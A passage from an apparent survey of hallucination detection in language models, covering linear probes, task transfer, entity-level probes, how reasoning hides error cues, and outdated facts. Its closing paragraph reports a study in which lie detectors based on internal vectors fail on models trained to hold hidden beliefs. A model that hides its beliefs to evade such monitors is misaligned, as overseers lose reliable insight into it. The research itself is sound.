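The method also needs a question with several clues. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the most influential keyword is probably the name, and deleting it removes both the evidence for Honolulu and the link to Chicago. Cheang and colleagues found that detectors fail on short questions like this one, and a second round of perturbation may add no information there.

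## Why the methods work mainly on factual questions

Most of the tests in the previous sections used questions with a short answer that someone could look up. Such questions are convenient for researchers, but they also suit the methods. Tracing an answer to its source requires four conditions:

1. The question has an identifiable subject, so that researchers can measure how much the answer draws on it.
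2. The answer is a fact that the model has stored or that a document supplies.
3. A short span of text carries the answer, which gives the detector a definite place to look.
4. People agree on how to check the answer, because a detector needs labels for training, or at least for testing.

SAT Probe needs all four, but other methods need fewer. RAUQ and SinkProbe don't have to locate a subject or a document, and an ordinary probe needs only labels and a position at which to read the vectors. A detector may therefore still work where the recall account doesn't apply, as SinkProbe did on mathematical word problems, but its score then doesn't show where the answer came from.

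### Tasks that break the conditions

An arithmetic question such as "What is 17 × 24?" has a short answer that is easy to check, but a model has probably not memorised it as a fact, so it has to calculate. It must read both numbers whether it calculates well or badly, so strong attention to them is weak evidence that the result is right. Tong and colleagues' keyword perturbation method was also weaker on arithmetic.

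In multi-step reasoning, the final answer may only repeat an earlier step's conclusion. If a model makes a mistake in its third step and reasons correctly from there, the answer still follows from the preceding text, so a detector that examines only the answer may find nothing unusual. When the steps are factual, such as naming a film's director and then the director's birthplace, recall methods could apply to each step, but someone has to identify the steps first.

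Code has no short span that contains the answer. Running a program on test cases gives a fairly good check, but correctness is a property of the whole program. Two correct programs may share hardly any lines. A bug may also be an omission, such as a missing check for division by zero, which leaves no faulty token to read. Some parts of a program do depend on factual recall, such as whether a library has a function with a certain name.

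When a model makes a forecast, the fact that would confirm or refute it doesn't exist yet. Even after the event, a single outcome is a poor check. If a model gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Only many forecasts together can show whether the model is well calibrated.

There is no agreed way to check whether advice or an opinion is correct. Whether someone should change jobs depends on what they want from work, and well-informed people will disagree about the best composer. For such questions, a high uncertainty score may reflect several reasonable answers, as in the question about diabetes medication. Advice usually contains factual claims, such as the dose of a drug, and a detector can assess those separately.

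Fiction is meant to break the second condition. A story about an invented detective should activate features for unknown names and draw little on stored facts about the detective, but this is not an error. The methods might still help when a story has to agree with a supplied text, such as a summary of earlier chapters.

The points about forecasts, opinion and fiction are arguments from the four conditions, not experimental results. Researchers have run experiments on arithmetic, reasoning and code, and many of these test whether a probe trained on one kind of task works on another.

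### Transfer between tasks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this on ten datasets with four Mistral and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The datasets included trivia, film roles, mathematical word problems, film reviews and sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The models wrote free-form answers, and the researchers trained linear probes on vectors at various positions. The probes usually worked best at the *exact answer*, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

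The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models when the training and test questions came from the same dataset:

| | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.77 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.72–0.83 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Pronouns and gender stereotypes (Winobias) | 0.77–0.82 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Questions with documents (HotpotQA) | 0.53–0.63 | 0.74–0.77 |

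Probes can detect errors outside factual recall if they are trained on labelled errors of the same kind. They did better on word problems than on trivia.

Moving the probe from the question to the answer raised the AUROC by about 0.18 on word problems and 0.09 on trivia. The larger gain on word problems fits the fact that a model still has to do the calculation after reading the question, while success on trivia depends largely on whether it already has the fact. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes that read only the question and found that they generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning. The end-of-question scores on word problems are still well above chance, perhaps because a probe can learn which problems are hard.

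Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. They report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, to count cases where the signal is reversed. Most of the reported values were above 0.5, but this number can't fall below 0.5, so a value slightly above it is hardly evidence that the probes transfer.

A more informative baseline is the lowest raw score that the model gave to any token of its exact answer. It needs no training, and probes trained on other datasets rarely beat it. The main exceptions were between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, and among three sets that test common-sense reasoning and inference. Probes also transferred from trivia to word problems, though less well in the other direction, and this transfer remained unexplained.

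The probes' failures to transfer are more convincing because the test favoured transfer. For each target dataset, the researchers used the layer and token position that worked best there. Someone applying a probe to a new task without labels couldn't identify them.

### Several directions for uncertainty

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of the model's vectors. If the model had one general signal for doubt, probes trained on different tasks should find similar directions.

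Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, compared directions from 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, school science, mathematics and code. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the directions were close to perpendicular to one another. Most probes worked on the dataset they were trained on, but their accuracy often fell close to chance on other datasets.

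A low cosine similarity alone doesn't prove that the signals are separate. Suppose two probes both find the same true direction s, but each adds its own random error n because of limited training data. If the errors are equally long and unrelated, the expected similarity is roughly

cos ≈ ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

If each probe's error is three times as long as s, the signal they share, their similarity is only 0.1. Poor performance on other datasets is therefore better evidence than the angles between the probes.

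In Qwen2.5-7B, probes did transfer among three sets of mathematical word problems and among several sets of factual questions. Probes also transferred better in chat models than in their base models. This suggests that further training can make the signals more similar, perhaps because it teaches a model to decline many kinds of question in the same way.

The results on code are weak evidence about whether probes can detect faulty programs. Cohen and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model's predicted token matched the reference. The first token often decides a factual answer, but a correct program can begin in many ways, and a faulty one may share its first token with the reference. A probe could therefore predict matches without detecting whether the program works.

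Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found similar angles with a different method in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers from the vector for the right one, then averaged the differences. The resulting directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions had cosine similarities below 0.15 in two small models, but were partly aligned in a third.

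Training on a mixture of tasks didn't help in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). Probes trained on every task except the target did much worse on the target, and rebuilding the target's direction by combining the directions from six other tasks worked about as poorly. The vectors clustered by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary to the difference between tasks. A probe trained on a mixture therefore learns where right and wrong answers lie within the clusters it was trained on, and a new task may form a cluster somewhere else.

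### Probes for invented names in long texts

The strongest evidence for a more general signal comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), who aimed to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. Their detector relaxes the first condition because it works without identifying the subject of the question, but it still needs short spans that someone can check.

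The models wrote long answers to questions about medicine, law, history and other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marked the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported or not. A linear probe near the end of the network estimated a risk for each token from the token's internal vector. An entity's risk was the highest risk among its tokens, which suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Part of the training also used the highest score in each span, so the probe didn't have to flag every word of a wrong phrase.

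A second version of the probe adds *LoRA adapters*, small trainable matrices in the model's own layers. They improve detection but also change the vectors, so the linear probe is better evidence about the original model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B:

| | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (LongFact), 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
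| Long answers (LongFact), 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench), 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench), 70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA), 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA), 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH), 8B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics (MATH), 70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

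The trivia scores look better partly because the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five or never. The uncertainty methods probably do worse on long answers because a text can continue in many acceptable ways. The probe was trained directly on long answers. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on them, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia.

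The medical results show that a detector can be useful for advice, but only for checking the names, numbers and other details in it. A reply could get all of these right and still recommend the wrong treatment.

The mathematics results are the most surprising, because the probes were not trained on mathematical solutions. For the larger model, the linear probe scored 0.07 higher than semantic entropy, so it probably uses more information than whatever makes repeated answers differ. For the smaller model, semantic entropy scored slightly higher (0.852 to 0.845), but the difference is too small to matter with 500 problems.

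Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. There are at least three other explanations.

One reason is that the probe had already been trained on numbers. Dates were among the most common entities in the long texts, and quantities and percentages also appeared often. A probe trained to flag doubtful figures such as "43.5 meters" might well respond to a doubtful figure in a calculation.

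Another possible explanation is the length of the solution. Mathematical solutions have no marked entities, so the score for each response was the highest score of any of its tokens. A longer response has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding some threshold, a 200-token solution has an 18% chance of exceeding it at least once, and an 800-token solution has a 55% chance. Wrong solutions are often longer, so the probe could get a fair AUROC without detecting any mistake. Comparing solutions of similar length would test this.

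The probe might also detect general uncertainty about the next token, which is useful in both settings. It reads a layer close to the output, where the vectors largely determine the next-token probabilities. But for the larger model, the probe scored far higher than entropy (0.86 versus 0.69), so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These results are more consistent with those of Orgad and colleagues than they seem. Both groups found some transfer from facts to mathematics, and Obeso and colleagues trained on far more varied texts than a single set of trivia questions. Neither experiment shows what the probe detects.

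The probes also worked on texts by other models, typically scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their results on their own model's texts. So much of the signal seems to come from the text itself, as with InterpDetect. All the probes did worse on texts by larger models, perhaps because those texts contain true facts that the smaller model never learned.

Even within factual text, many errors wrongly connect real things, as when a biography gives the wrong year for someone's election to a real academy. The method is not designed to catch these errors, although the annotation sometimes did so by marking a whole phrase. The labels are also imperfect. The annotation pipeline found 81% of the errors that researchers had planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

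The best probes found about 70% of the invented entities in long answers, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The researchers also used the probes to stop a model from answering difficult factual questions when the risk of hallucination was high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, a trade-off the researchers consider impractical for ordinary use.

### Models that reason before answering

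Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes errors less common but may also make the remaining ones harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without written reasoning. One of the models, a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, specialises in such reasoning. The next table uses the probability of the chosen option in multiple-choice questions as the detector:

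| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version, science (ARC) | 67% | 88% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, common sense | 59% | 72% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, academic subjects (MMLU) | 55% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science (ARC) | 91% | 98% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 90% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
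| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects (MMLU) | 81% | 92% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The AUROC fell in every row, but some of these figures are based on few errors. With reasoning, Llama got only about 27 of the 1,172 ARC questions wrong, so its AUROC there is imprecise. The fall on MMLU for the DeepSeek-R1 version is much more reliable, because that model still made more than 3,000 errors.

Reasoning corrected many errors, probably the ones that were easiest to detect, and the errors that survived may have had high probabilities from the start. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning weakened the signal for any particular answer. Comparing only the questions that a model got wrong both times would separate the two effects.

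Reasoning might hide uncertainty at the answer itself because, once the model has concluded that the answer is B, it only has to copy the letter. Copying produces a confident prediction whether or not the conclusion is right. Any doubt would have appeared earlier, when the model was choosing between B and the alternatives.

The same difficulty should affect methods that trace an answer to its source. The answer may draw directly on the model's own reasoning, while the reasoning drew on the subject's name or the document. A detector that measures attention only from the answer would miss that earlier step. This follows from how the methods work, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test it. Their results don't cover probes either, because they left out detectors that need training. Among the methods they did test on longer answers, those that compare several samples were more robust to reasoning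 than those that use internal states or ask the model to rate itself.

Newer results suggest that some of the signal can be recovered from the reasoning. Braun and colleagues tested their U-Space score, which combines entropy with directions for doubt, on three reasoning models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters, using trivia, olympiad mathematics and two sets of difficult academic questions. To control for length, they sorted the outputs into ten groups by number of tokens, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results:

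| | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the output | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Trained internal directions (Feature-Gaps) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| U-Space score | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Counting tokens predicts errors about as well as most of the established methods. This makes it more plausible that length explains the probes' results on MATH, although the models and benchmarks differ. When length was controlled for, the U-Space score beat the best alternative by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the model.

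Even so, an AUROC of 0.69 is modest. It is an average over factual and mathematical questions, so it doesn't show which kind of error the score detects. The results support looking for uncertainty throughout the reasoning, but they don't show that anyone can trace a reasoned answer to a stored fact.

### False facts that a model recalls correctly

A detector that measures recall can fail even on a question that meets all four conditions. A model trained before September 2022 would have learned that Elizabeth II is the British monarch. If someone asks it today who the monarch is, it can recognise the subject, retrieve the fact and answer with high confidence, but the answer is now false.

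Outdated facts also spoil calibration. Suppose a detector correctly assigned a probability of p₀ to a group of answers when training ended, and that a share r of these facts changes each year. If the wrong answers stay wrong, the share of right answers after t years is

p(t) = p₀(1 − r)ᵗ

If an answer has a probability p₀ = 0.95 of being correct when training ends, and the fact has a probability r = 0.05 of changing each year, the probability that the answer is still correct falls to 0.86 after two years. The model's vectors haven't changed, so the detector still gives 0.95. A system could treat questions about office-holders or prices as time-sensitive and look up the answer, but that decision depends on the kind of question, not on how well the model recalls the fact.

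A falsehood learned in training is a similar problem, but a detector has some chance of catching it. Texts about a popular misconception often include corrections, so the model may have learned both versions. In van Dijk's comparison, detectors did well on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues report that a direction computed from 50 such questions picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% when using the answer's probability. A direction computed from science questions did not carry over to the misconception questions. However, true answers about misconceptions may be worded more cautiously than false ones, and a detector could learn that difference in wording. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its claims may have changed.

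If the training texts all repeat the same falsehood, the model has no correct version to retrieve, so its internal states during recall should look like those for a true fact. This is an inference, but a result from Orgad and colleagues is consistent with it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once.

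The researchers then trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single answer. Consistently wrong answers to trivia questions were among the hardest to recognise, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers. The probes recognised consistent errors better on mathematical word problems, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.91. These figures measure how well a probe separates one pattern from all the others, not false answers from true ones. A consistent error can also come from a misleading association with the subject, even if the training data contains no false statement.

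Unlike a hallucination, a lie conflicts with what the model internally treats as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that lie detectors based on internal vectors or token probabilities became much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.
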